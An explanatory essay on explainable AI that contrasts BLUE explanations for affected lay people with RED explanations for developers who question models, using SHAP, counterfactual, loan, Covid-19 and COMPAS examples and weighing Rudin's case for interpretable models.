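# BLUE and RED explainable AI: explanations for the people who use a model and explanations for questioning it

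## What an AI explanation is, and what red and blue teams do

Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods that show how an AI model works or why it gave a particular output. People want these explanations for different reasons. Someone who was refused a bank loan may want to know why, and whether a second application might succeed. An engineer at the bank may want to know whether the model relies on something it shouldn't. BLUE XAI serves the first kind of need and RED XAI the second. The colours come from the blue and red teams of computer security.

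The model is usually a function that a computer has fitted to examples. A lender, for instance, collects records of past applicants, each listing *features* such as income, debt and age, along with the outcome of the loan. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the function to make its outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The lender can then enter a new applicant's features and get back a score, the model's *prediction*. Somebody still has to choose a cut-off to turn that score into a decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) point out in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that refusing credit is different from predicting default, because a lender may well accept a risky borrower at a high enough interest rate.

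A person can read a short decision tree from top to bottom, but not a large neural network, which may hold millions of interconnected variables. People therefore use *post hoc* explanations, which they compute after a model has been trained. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) separate post hoc methods from models that are transparent by design. They define explainability relative to an audience, since details that are clear to a statistician may mean nothing to a borrower.

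### Scores for the inputs

*Attribution* gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one output. In an image, the features are pixels, and researchers display the scores as a heat map over the picture, called a *saliency map*. One early method computes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the prediction would change if that pixel changed slightly. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the prediction and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, giving larger shares to the neurons that contributed more, until every pixel has some part of the total.

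For data in tables the best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on an idea from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the joint payoff of a cooperative game among its players. SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. The share of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

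Here *N* is the set of all *d* features, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The bracket is what *i* adds when it joins the group. If the features become known one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of *S* come before *i*, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average of what it adds over all possible orders.

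A hypothetical lender's model gives every application a refusal risk between 0 and 1. The estimated risk is 0.20 with no feature known, 0.35 with only income known, 0.30 with only debt known and 0.55 with both. Income and debt can be added in only two orders, and each order has a weight of one half.

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Debt, then income | 0.25 | 0.10 |
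| Average | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Income receives 0.20 and debt 0.15, which together account for the whole rise of 0.35. Alone, income adds 0.15 and debt adds 0.10. The remaining 0.10 appears only when the two are combined, and the averaging splits it evenly between them. Someone who sees only the final scores cannot tell that part of the rise came from the combination.

Shapley proved that no other rule meets four conditions at once: the scores must add up to the total; interchangeable features must get equal scores; a feature that never adds anything must get zero; and when two games are combined, their scores must combine in the same way. Every extra feature doubles the number of groups, so an exact calculation is generally impractical beyond about twenty features, and SHAP programs usually work from a sample of the groups. For models built from decision trees, a faster method gives exact scores.

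### Changes that would reverse the decision

A *counterfactual explanation* states what change to the input would have changed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant earning £30,000 who learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. Their ideal is the "closest possible world", the smallest change that leads to a different result, though they add that several different counterfactuals may help a person more than the nearest one. Anyone who can alter the inputs and watch the output can find counterfactuals without looking inside the model.

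Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that the feature with the largest Shapley score can have no influence on a decision, so the scores can be a poor guide to which features are worth changing. In one of their examples, three features receive scores of 6, 6 and 10, for a total prediction of 22, and the system makes a positive decision whenever the prediction reaches 1. The third feature has the largest score, but it raises the prediction only when one of the other two is present, and in that case the prediction has already passed the cut-off.

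The invented lender shows a related gap. Here an unknown feature is set to a typical value. A typical income would lower the applicant's risk to 0.30, and a typical debt would lower it to 0.35. If the lender refuses everyone above 0.40, either change is enough. If the cut-off is 0.32, only the change in income works, and at 0.25 she needs both. The Shapley scores are 0.20 for income and 0.15 for debt in all three cases, so on their own they don't show which changes would be enough.

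Even a correct counterfactual can invite conclusions it doesn't support. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account who learns that $14,000 would get her the loan. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that being two years older makes no difference, but the counterfactual guarantees neither. The researchers also worked out when a counterfactual of this kind holds for a decision tree trained on German credit data. Their hypothetical applicant would get the loan with savings of 100 marks or more, but opening a checking account would void that guarantee, and changing jobs might too.

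### Inspection of the internal parts

Attribution and counterfactuals relate inputs to outputs, while another family of methods examines what happens in between. When a network processes an input, each layer produces numbers called *activations*, which researchers can read, search for patterns and alter. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on the activations to test whether a given property, such as the grammatical role of a word, can be recovered from them. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks the activations down into thousands of simpler components, and researchers hope that each stands for one recognisable thing. Circuit discovery is the search for the sub-network responsible for a particular behaviour. Researchers call this work *mechanistic interpretability* when it aims to establish cause and effect, normally by changing a component and checking whether the behaviour changes.

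In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that an attribution method such as a saliency map can show which region of an image mattered without showing how the network used it. They regard attribution as useful for triage, debugging and a first audit, but insufficient on its own when someone needs to know how the computation runs. They also acknowledge that studying the computation itself takes a great deal of computing and researchers' time, that many of the components sparse autoencoders produce may play no causal role, and that a discovered circuit may be only one of several that produce the behaviour.

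In BIFOLD's *New Whitepaper on XAI*, Wojciech Samek, a Berlin researcher on explanation methods, describes three waves of explainable AI research. Researchers first explained single decisions pixel by pixel, then turned to individual neurons and what they encode. In the third wave, they aim to explain the whole model systematically, so that one could check, for instance, whether a skin cancer model follows the rule that doctors use.

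### Faithfulness

An explanation of any of these kinds can be wrong. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, and *plausibility* is how convincing it sounds. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses the danger of explanations that are plausible but not faithful, particularly with language models, which can produce fluent and persuasive reasons that had no part in the output. A faithful explanation can also be implausible, for example when it shows that a model based its diagnosis on something silly.

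A doctor may use an explanation to judge whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. A developer may use one to check whether a wrong prediction came from a spurious feature, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. An unfaithful explanation leads the doctor to rely on the model for the wrong reasons and the developer to fix the wrong thing.

Measuring faithfulness is harder than defining it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three accepted tests. *Sufficiency* keeps only the features that the explanation picks out and checks whether the model's score stays close to the original. *Comprehensiveness* deletes those features and checks whether the score falls. *Infidelity* perturbs the input and compares the output change predicted by the attribution scores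 with the actual change. The paper proves that any two of these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

Suppose a model reads the review "Excellent, not bad" and gives a probability of 0.9 that it is positive. One explanation picks out "excellent" and another picks out "not". Sufficiency measures whether the chosen word is enough to support the prediction on its own. "Excellent" alone still scores 0.9, while "not" alone scores 0.3, so the first explanation does better. Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction depends on the chosen word by deleting it. Without "excellent" the review reads "not bad" and scores 0.8, while without "not" it reads "Excellent, bad" and scores 0.5, so the second explanation does better. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general demand for faithfulness leaves choices like this open, and that whoever runs the test has to justify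 them by how the explanation will be used.

### Sound methods that disagree

Practitioners often get conflicting explanations from different methods. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem, and 84% of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) said that they met it in their daily work. Two methods can disagree without either being faulty, but sometimes one is. Barez and colleagues note that some attribution methods barely respond to changes in the model's parameters, which is a serious flaw in a method meant to explain the model.

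Sarpong and Commey give a small example in which a model multiplies two numbers. Both inputs are 1, so the output is 1. If the explanation compares this with a starting point where both inputs are 0, each input gets a score of one half. If the first input starts at 1 and the second at 0, the first gets a score of zero and the second gets a score of one. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, but changing the starting point changes the question.

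The same thing happens inside SHAP, because someone has to decide what it means for a feature to be "not known". Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) examine two options in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* The *interventional* version fills in the missing features without regard to the known ones. The *observational* version fills them in with values that usually occur with the known ones. They trained a linear model on health records from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, leaving out body mass index. The interventional version gave body mass index a score of zero, as it must for any feature the model doesn't use. The observational version gave it some of the credit because it is correlated with features the model does use, such as waist circumference.

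Whether the interventional or the observational version is right depends on what one wants to know. A refused borrower cares about the bank's model. Chen and colleagues took real loan records and set each applicant's top-ranked features to average values, which lowered the predicted risk of default far more when the ranking was interventional. A biologist looking for genes that affect the response to a drug cares little about any particular model. The same researchers simulated such a response from 40 genes out of 1,000, so that they knew the right answer. With a model that tends to pick one gene out of a correlated group, the observational ranking recovered more of the 40. However, the interventional version can test the model on combinations of features that never occur in life, and the observational version can attribute a prediction to a feature that the model ignores. An explanation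 that doesn't state which version produced it is hard to use for either purpose.

### Red teams and blue teams

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours red and blue to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for the Prussians and red pieces for the enemy. In the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began to use red teams to assess the security of classified systems, and the practice then spread to commercial computing and, more recently, to AI.

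The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines both teams in its security glossary. A *red team* is authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation. It aims to improve the organisation's security by showing what a successful attack would lead to and what works for the defenders. A *blue team* defends the organisation's systems against these mock attackers, typically over a long period and with a neutral group as referee. NIST also defines a blue team as a group that looks for weaknesses in a network and recommends remedies, often before a red team comes in.

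The red team attacks so that someone can fix what it finds. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each weakness, rank it by risk, repair it and check that the repair has not caused a new problem. Without those steps, in their view, red teaming is only for show. They also want a dedicated blue team to work alongside the red one for as long as the system exists.

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, borrowed the two colours for explanations. A BLUE explanation is for the person who uses a model or is affected by its decision, typically a lay person such as a bank customer or a patient. It should be easy to understand, and it serves that person's trust, rights and values. A RED explanation is for the technical expert who builds, audits or studies the model. It may be complicated, but it has to be faithful. The expert uses it to question the model, find and repair faults, and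 learn from a model that works well. The same SHAP scores can be a BLUE explanation in a letter to an applicant and a RED one on an engineer's screen, so the colour does not depend on the method alone.

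## The argument for separating RED from BLUE explanations

In *Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) argue that progress in explainable AI has been slow because researchers pursue incompatible goals under one name. They want the field to separate the RED goals from the BLUE ones, and they think it badly needs more methods for questioning models.

Biecek and Samek took the form of their argument from the statistician Leo Breiman. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. Most wrote down an equation for how the data might have arisen, such as a linear regression, and drew conclusions from its coefficients. A minority, which Breiman put at 2%, treated that process as unknown and judged a model by how well it predicted. He thought the majority's habits had led to irrelevant theory and doubtful conclusions, and had kept statisticians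 away from exciting problems. Biecek and Samek similarly argue that BLUE concerns dominate recent surveys of explainable AI, while many of the promising problems are RED.

They set out the typical case in a table with four rows, which in slightly simplified form runs as follows.

| | RED | BLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Why people produce explanations | Research on data, exploring models, debugging models | Responsible models, legal issues, trust, ethics |
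| When people use them | Mostly while training the model | Mostly once the model is in use |
| Who reads them | Developers, AI researchers and other power users | Lay users, customers, patients |
| What they should be like | Faithful to the model and the data, actionable | Simple and easy to understand |

The names come from the top row. RED stands for research, explore and debug, and BLUE takes one letter each from responsiBle, Legal, trUst and Ethics. Biecek and Samek add that many applications involve both perspectives to some extent. Even for the typical case, "actionable" looks misplaced under RED alone, because a refused borrower who hopes to reapply also needs an explanation she can act on.

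### Five fallacies

Biecek and Samek trace much of the confusion to five beliefs they consider false. One is that every model is either interpretable or a black box. Nobody can take in a decision tree with hundreds of variables, even though people usually call decision trees and linear models transparent. Biecek and Samek think that as few as ten parameters make a model hard to analyse. They also worry that people who call a model transparent will assume it is correct and free of bias.

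They also don't expect anyone to find a single best method, because methods measure different things, such as a feature's relevance, the output's sensitivity to it, or its interactions with other features, and make different assumptions about the data. The papers that introduced SHAP and its rival LIME, which fits a small linear model around one prediction, each list some desirable properties and then present a method that has them, so a reader could easily conclude that the choice of method is settled.

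Biecek and Samek also reject the idea of a "true explanation" that a method should approximate. In medical imaging, researchers often compare a saliency map with a doctor's outline of the tumour and judge the map by how much the two overlap. But a map that doesn't match the outline may accurately describe a model that relies on the wrong part of the image. For some problems nobody can draw such an outline, and some decisions have several equally valid explanations. They accept this kind of test only in tightly controlled settings.

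Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, disagrees. He argues that a true answer exists, which is the causal model of the system in question, and that researchers have hardly tried to find it. He offers a proof that the true causal model is enough to answer every core question about data, models and decisions. The proof shows less than it seems to, because he defines a correct answer as one that matches the true causal model. Still, his distinction between causes in the world and causes inside the model clarifies the tumour example. The doctor's outline describes the patient, and the saliency map is supposed to describe the network, so the two can differ and both be correct.

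The remaining fallacies concern the audience. Reviewers often ask for a user study before they accept a new explanation method, but Biecek and Samek object that end users never see the explanations that developers use during training. Even when a study makes sense, researchers may pick the wrong participants, such as medical students for a tool meant for expert radiologists. Biecek and Samek would judge a method by whether it measurably benefits its intended reader. They also deny that explanations exist mainly to raise users' trust, since many users are unwilling or unable to read them and developers have other reasons to want them.

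But developers can misread explanations too. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should test whether explanations help people with particular tasks, including debugging. They would measure how well people do the task, not whether people find the explanation convincing. This is compatible with what Biecek and Samek say about measurable benefit, but not with the suggestion that RED methods can mostly do without human tests.

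Only these last two fallacies support a division by audience. Someone could agree that no single method is best and that transparency comes in degrees, yet see no need to separate RED from BLUE explanations.

### What RED researchers should work on

Biecek and Samek propose five lines of research. The first is to combine explanations that complement each other. They recall the story of the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant and imagine a different animal. A developer who sees only average effects, or only single predictions, likewise has a partial view of the model. Existing tools let people change a variable and watch the result, or ask a dialogue system for one explanation after another, but researchers know little about how best to combine explanations.

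Biecek and Samek also want benchmarks and shared software. They point to competitions such as the Netflix Prize, for recommending films, and CASP, for predicting the shapes of proteins, which drove progress for years, and they think debugging could benefit in the same way. A method that finds faults the others miss would be valuable even if it finds fewer faults overall, so they don't want the benchmarks to be used to pick a single winner.

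They think no fixed list of methods will be enough, because developers often don't know what they are looking for. They call for an "explorer mindset" and would like universities to teach it. Some of the work can be automated. For example, a program could group thousands of explanations by similarity so that a person can check each group quickly.

The fourth line concerns what Breiman called the *Rashomon effect*, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses describe the same murder differently. For many datasets, a large number of models predict about equally well but work in different ways. These models form the *Rashomon set*. A developer can compare them to see where they agree, and then choose one for its robustness, fit with medical knowledge or lower risk of discrimination. Researchers can also calculate how much each variable matters across the whole set, which gives a range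 instead of a single score. If one good model relies heavily on a variable and another hardly uses it, the data don't determine how important it is.

Finally, explanations can help scientists learn from a model that works. Biecek and Samek mention studies of the chess knowledge inside AlphaZero and a new structural class of antibiotics that researchers discovered with the help of explainable deep learning. This use fits the analogy with security less well, because nobody is looking for a weakness. But as in debugging, the reader is technical, needs a faithful explanation and can cope with a complicated one.

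### A Covid-19 model in both colours

Biecek and Samek illustrate the difference with a model that estimates a person's risk of dying from Covid-19. A health service could use it to decide whom to vaccinate first. Biecek (2023) builds several such models step by step in *Explanation is a process*, using records from epidemiological interviews. He trains them on cases from spring 2020 and checks them on cases from that summer.

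The records include whether each patient had a fever or a cough and whether they went to hospital. Biecek removes these variables because the score has to be ready before a person is infected, when nobody can know them. He keeps sex, age and five kinds of illness: cardiovascular, neurological and kidney disease, diabetes and cancer.

A patient who has to wait for her vaccine may ask why. She could learn from a BLUE explanation that age counts most and that her record shows none of the five illnesses. If she has diabetes, which is one of the five, she now knows that the record is wrong and can have it corrected. Her doctor may notice that lung disease is not on the list, and so have a reason to consider more than the score when a patient has bad lungs.

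A developer asks what the model has learned and whether it will keep working. Biecek's simplest model uses only a person's age group, which it looks up in US mortality statistics. It gives a 25-year-old with diabetes a risk of 0.00045, the same as it would give a healthy 25-year-old. For the other models, the developer can draw *partial dependence* curves. She sets everyone's age to 40, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other ages. Biecek and Samek compare these curves across several models, for people with and without other illnesses. When little was known about the disease, a pattern that appeared in every model was worth investigating.

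Neither the patient nor the developer would learn from these explanations who is missing from the data. The interviews cover only people who had symptoms and tested positive, and Biecek notes that cases without symptoms are more common among young adults. The models therefore probably overstate the risk for young people who catch the virus. Even an explanation that is entirely faithful to the model can leave this out, so the developer also has to know how the data were collected.

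### One refused loan

Simplifying an explanation can make it less faithful to the model. Suppose a lender's model starts from an average risk of 0.20 and gives one applicant a risk of 0.65. Her income adds 0.18, her debt 0.12, her postcode 0.09 and the age of her account 0.06. The lender refuses her and sends a letter with the top two reasons, income and debt. Together they account for 0.30 of the 0.45 rise, or 67%. Adding the postcode would increase that share to 87%.

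At the same lender, a developer pools the attribution scores of all applicants. For each feature she averages the size of the scores and ignores the sign, because postcodes that raise the risk would otherwise cancel out postcodes that lower it. Income ranks first nationally, but when she repeats the calculation by region, postcode dominates in one of them. Perhaps people in some neighbourhoods there really do repay less often, for reasons the other features miss. The model may also be using postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity, or a branch may have recorded its defaults wrongly. She can't tell which it is from the scores, so she has to inspect the records, retrain the model without postcode and compare the results.

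The applicant's letter is accurate, but she may wrongly conclude from it that her address played no part. A longer letter would prevent that mistake, but if the model had forty features, a complete list would make the reasons that matter most to her hard to find. The developer needs more than a short list, because a report with only the top two features nationally might hide the fault she needs to find. A lender that decides where to cut the list may also have its own reasons to end it before postcode.

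The simple explanation is incomplete, but it can still be accurate. The letter and the regional comparison come from the same attributions, so both readers need those attributions to be faithful. The bottom row of Biecek and Samek's table therefore should not be read as allowing BLUE explanations to be unfaithful. Moshkovitz and colleagues treat faithfulness as necessary in most cases, but they accept that a summary often loses some of it to be usable. They argue that whether this loss is acceptable depends on what the reader will do with the summary.

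### Two colours or more

Breiman defended his own division as "pretty clear cut" because it depended only on whether the statistician models the inside of the box. Biecek and Samek's division has four rows, and it works well only when all four put a person on the same side. They do for the refused borrower, who is a lay person, reads the explanation after the model is in use, cares about her rights, and needs simple language. They also do for the developer.

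A doctor is hard to classify as a BLUE or RED reader. The table lists lay users, customers and patients under BLUE, while the Covid-19 example puts the doctor there beside the patient. Timing favours BLUE, since a doctor uses a finished model and usually can't retrain it. But a doctor has medical expertise, may want a lot of detail, and may spot a medical absurdity that a programmer would miss. When Biecek and Samek discuss user studies, they treat the lay user, the expert radiologist and the AI developer as three readers who benefit in different ways.

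Later writers have accommodated this third reader. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) keeps BLUE and RED but divides BLUE in two according to expertise. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) separates developers, operators and subjects, which would make the doctor an operator and the patient a subject. It recommends explanations of a model's inner workings for developers, and examples or counterfactuals for the other two groups. That advice still puts doctor and patient on the same side, which gives the original scheme some support. The doctor is probably best described as a BLUE reader with some RED questions, and a scheme that omits those questions will serve doctors badly.

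Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that Breiman's two cultures left out models that are both accurate and simple enough to read. One culture wanted to describe how the data arose and the other wanted accuracy, so neither looked for such models. Separating RED from BLUE could lead researchers to overlook explanations that let a doctor test a model without any programming.

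Biecek and Samek claim only that the field has at least two goals, and they are happy to add colours as long as each group has clear objectives. Two are enough for their immediate purpose, because a single method that fails with lay readers but helps an engineer shows that reviewers shouldn't demand the same test of every method. Designing a hospital system requires more than two. Karimi divides the field differently, by whether a question concerns the data, the model or a particular decision. His categories don't correspond to the colours, because a borrower and a developer may both ask why the model refused one applicant.

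Biecek and Samek suggest two further colours. *Purple XAI* would cover methods that serve both developers and end users, and they place SHAP firmly in that group. *Yellow XAI* would cover work on processes, frameworks and benchmarks for evaluating explanations, without a specified audience. Purple is a large concession, because it leaves the colours to classify purposes and ways of testing instead of methods. Placing SHAP there is also in tension with the paper's earlier remark that SHAP may be very hard to understand without technical knowledge. The two claims may both be true, as with the loan letter, where the applicant benefits from the scores because someone has selected two of them and put them into words. That translation is a separate task, and it can go wrong even when the scores are right.

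### Rudin's objection

The best-known argument against explaining black boxes comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants people to use models that they can read directly whenever a decision seriously affects someone's life. Her case rests partly on accuracy. With structured data and meaningful features, she finds little difference between complicated models and simple ones. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, and that takes more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate:

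- predict an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20;
- predict one if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences;
- predict one if the person has more than three prior offences, and otherwise predict none.

Rudin's other main argument is that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model completely, the model would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know when. Even an explanation that reproduces the model's predictions may reach them differently. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. She also points out that saliency maps of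 the same picture for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" can look almost the same.

Biecek and Samek answer that Rudin's criticism concerns only the aims of BLUE XAI. They read her as objecting to the use of explanations to cover up or justify a model that may not work. RED explanations have the opposite purpose, and developers can and should use them on any model, especially when the stakes are high.

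The answer doesn't fit what Rudin wrote. She names troubleshooting, alongside high-stakes decisions, as one of the two main reasons to want an interpretable model. She argues that someone who adds an explanation to a flawed black box then has "two models rather than one" to troubleshoot. The COMPAS dispute is also a RED case by Biecek and Samek's own definition, since ProPublica was auditing the model. And because RED explanations above all have to be faithful, an argument that explanations are unfaithful applies to them at least as strongly as to BLUE ones.

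A weaker version of the answer holds. A developer can treat an explanation as a lead and check it. If the attributions wrongly point to postcode, she loses a day retraining the model and learns that postcode was harmless. A borrower has no such check and may plan the next two years around a false reason. Rudin grants that explanations can expose faults. She describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", printed on the image to indicate the type of equipment, and writes that "even an explainable model" would have revealed this. But checking protects a developer only against false alarms, not against faults that the explanation fails to show.

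Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is also narrower than it looks, because by an explanation she means a second model that imitates the first. An exact Shapley score doesn't imitate anything. It is one correctly calculated average, and the danger is in reading more into it. Rudin would rather call such results summaries of predictions, which is a fair description for a developer. Even so, in a statement to the US Senate, she called LIME and SHAP ineffective and untrustworthy.

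How widely her alternative applies depends on the data. In her 2025 paper, Rudin distinguishes noisy problems from problems where the input determines the answer. No one can tell for certain from an application form whether a person will repay a loan, whereas a picture of a chair always shows a chair. When the outcome is noisy, complicated models tend to fit the noise, many models do about equally well, and a large enough set of good models is likely to contain simple ones. For Rudin, the Rashomon sets that Biecek and Samek want to explore are therefore the reason developers can often do without a black box. She learned this while predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, and because the power engineers could understand the simple model, their comments helped her team correct the data.

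Predicting loan defaults and predicting Covid-19 deaths are both noisy problems with data in tables, so Rudin's objection is strongest for the same examples that best illustrate RED and BLUE. The invented lender could try a scorecard that fits on a sheet of paper, and its developer could then read each postcode's weight directly. Biecek's tutorial leaves open whether a well-chosen simple model would have matched its best model, a forest of 242 small decision trees. The forest beat his other models, including a single tree with seven leaves, but he built that tree with CART, a 1984 method that adds one split at a time without searching for the best tree overall. Rudin warns against judging all simple trees by CART, and newer programs can find much better ones.

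The case for post hoc methods is much stronger for images and language. Neural networks dominate both fields, and Rudin told AIhub, a news site about AI research, that nobody yet knows what it would mean for a large language model to be interpretable. Rudin, Moshkovitz and their colleagues also accept in their 2026 paper that post hoc methods are often the only tools available for such models. Elsewhere, Rudin still defends simple models. INFORMS (2026) reported that at a conference in April 2026 she again argued that when many models are equally good, people can choose a simple one.

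Even a readable model needs to be questioned. *Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025) cites an attack on image classifiers that justify each answer by pointing to similar examples. After a subtle change to a picture of a bird, the classifier gave pictures of cars as its reasons. These classifiers were neural networks, so the attack is little evidence about a five-line scorecard. It does support Biecek and Samek's view that people should test a model however interpretable its makers call it.

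RED XAI is therefore useful in fewer cases than Biecek and Samek claim. A lender should first find out whether a simple model works well enough. If none does, or if the task involves images or language, RED explanations are useful as a source of leads to investigate.

### Secrecy

Biecek and Samek give another reason the public sees less RED work. A company has to show BLUE explanations to its customers, so those methods soon become known. But it may keep secret the tools that help its engineers build better models, either to preserve a competitive advantage or to protect the model's security. Some RED methods may therefore be developed outside universities and never published.

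It is plausible that companies hide their best debugging tools, but this weakens the claim that researchers neglect RED XAI. A shortage of published papers could mean that few people work on the problem or that many do so in private. More research would help if the problem is neglected, but if the work is secret, people need access to the existing tools, particularly outside auditors, who may not know the tools exist.

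### Model Science

In *Model Science*, Biecek and Samek place explanation within a larger discipline. A data scientist typically starts with one dataset, builds many models and keeps the best, whereas a model scientist would start with one trained model and study it with many datasets, some of them artificial. Model science has four parts: verification checks whether the model works, explanation describes how it works, control changes what it does, and interface covers how people interact with it. RED and BLUE remain as two perspectives within explanation.

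The most concrete proposal is a scale for how severely someone has tested a model. The examples on the right apply the scale to the invented lender.

| Level | The test | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, or none for a new use | It uses a mortgage model for car loans without checking it |
| 1 | On the training data | It scores the same applicants the model learned from |
| 2 | On separate data of the same kind | It sets aside a random fifth of the applicants |
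| 3 | On data from another time, place or device | It tries the model on next year's applicants, or in a new region |
| 4 | A search for failures without access to the inside | A tester poses as an applicant and gives a relative's postcode |
| 5 | A search for failures with full access | A tester uses gradients to find the smallest lie that secures a loan |

Biecek and Samek observe that people rarely test models at the higher levels. Auditors in banks use level 3 for important models such as credit scores, and the Covid-19 tutorial also uses it, with a model trained on spring data and tested on summer data. The lender could miss its postcode problem at level 2 because the test applicants come from the same regions and records as the training applicants, so a branch's recording error would make the model look accurate on both groups. A test on correctly recorded data from another year or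 region might expose the problem.

However, a model that meets a higher level doesn't necessarily meet the lower ones. Levels 1 to 3 vary the data, whereas levels 4 and 5 add an opponent and vary what that opponent can see. A credit model could resist every dishonest applicant this year and still fail in a recession next year. Biecek and Samek also describe each level as the model "working fine" on a certain kind of data, without saying how well it has to work. If a lender reports level 4, a regulator knows what kind of test it ran but still needs the results.

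Biecek and Samek are more favourable towards user studies in their 2025 paper than in their 2024 paper. They now recommend them to people who design explanation tools, and they cite an experiment in which data scientists misread the output of such tools and became too confident in the model. Data scientists are RED readers, the group for whom Biecek and Samek had seen the least need for such studies in 2024.

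## Who explanations are made for: evidence from surveys and interviews

People other than the developer and the borrower also use or examine a credit model. Managers decide whether to buy it, loan officers work with it, compliance staff check it, and a regulator may ask questions about it. Researchers who have classified these people as BLUE or RED disagree about some of them. There is also a dispute about whether RED explanations are the neglected kind. Paper counts and interviews with practitioners can help settle it, because the answer depends on what researchers and companies do.

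### Colours for the other readers

*Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) divides the audience for explanations into six groups: developers, designers, owners, users, regulators and society. It colours developers and designers red and the other four groups in two shades of blue, which stand for different degrees of expertise. Doctors and bankers are not a separate group among the six, but they appear as domain experts in a second list, which the researchers compiled from earlier papers.

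Their framework has three levels of explanation. The first aims at accuracy and mainly serves developers, so they connect it with RED XAI. They connect the other two with BLUE XAI. At the second level, experts question the system and help to refine it, and at the third, a language model puts the explanation into plain words for the public. The second level fits BLUE XAI badly, because an expert who corrects a model is doing something close to debugging.

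In one example from Bello and colleagues, a bank refuses an applicant with a credit score of 580 and an income of $28,000. The SHAP values are −0.35 for the credit score, −0.25 for income, −0.15 for debt and +0.10 for length of employment, and GPT-4 turns them into a few sentences. The applicant then asks what a higher income would do. GPT-4 replies that at around $50,000 the contribution of income might rise to zero or above, and only then offers to run a simulation. A developer could answer the same question by running the model, but the applicant gets a guess that could be mistaken for a model result. Bello and colleagues have not yet tested the framework on real users, and they list factual errors by language models as one of its risks.

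*Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (Herrera and Calderón, 2025) uses the BLUE and RED labels in LoBOX, a proposal for governing AI systems that nobody can fully explain. Under LoBOX, an institution first removes avoidable obscurity, such as poor documentation. It then restricts the use of any model that remains obscure, and relies on audits and appeals where explanations fail. Herrera and Calderón assign RED explanations to developers, data scientists, compliance officers and auditors, and BLUE explanations to regulators, campaigners and the public, including patients and other affected citizens.

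Biecek and Samek separate readers mainly by technical knowledge, but LoBOX separates them by whether they are inside or outside the institution. Under LoBOX, a bank's compliance officer gets a RED explanation and the regulator who checks the bank gets a BLUE one, even though the regulator may know just as much about models and has more reason to look for faults that the bank has missed.

One of the LoBOX examples contradicts the original table. An imaginary welfare agency rejects applicants automatically without giving reasons. After an audit, it adds specific reasons for each refusal, references to the rules, and a way to appeal. Herrera and Calderón call these changes "RED XAI interventions". But the explanation is BLUE by the table's criteria, because its reader is a lay person, the system is already in use, and the purpose is to protect her rights. Their definition later in the paper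 also lists appeal routes and simple reasons under BLUE.

Herrera and Calderón's loan example has a similar problem. In it, banks use SHAP and counterfactuals to justify refusals to customers, who can't understand the results. Herrera and Calderón call these tools RED, although Biecek and Samek meant the colour to describe an explanation's purpose and reader rather than the tool.

| Reader | Biecek and Samek | Bello and colleagues | Herrera and Calderón |
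|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | RED | RED | RED |
| Auditor | RED | Not listed | RED |
| Regulator | Not listed | BLUE | BLUE |
| Doctor | BLUE | BLUE | Both |
| Patient or borrower | BLUE | BLUE | BLUE, except in the welfare example |

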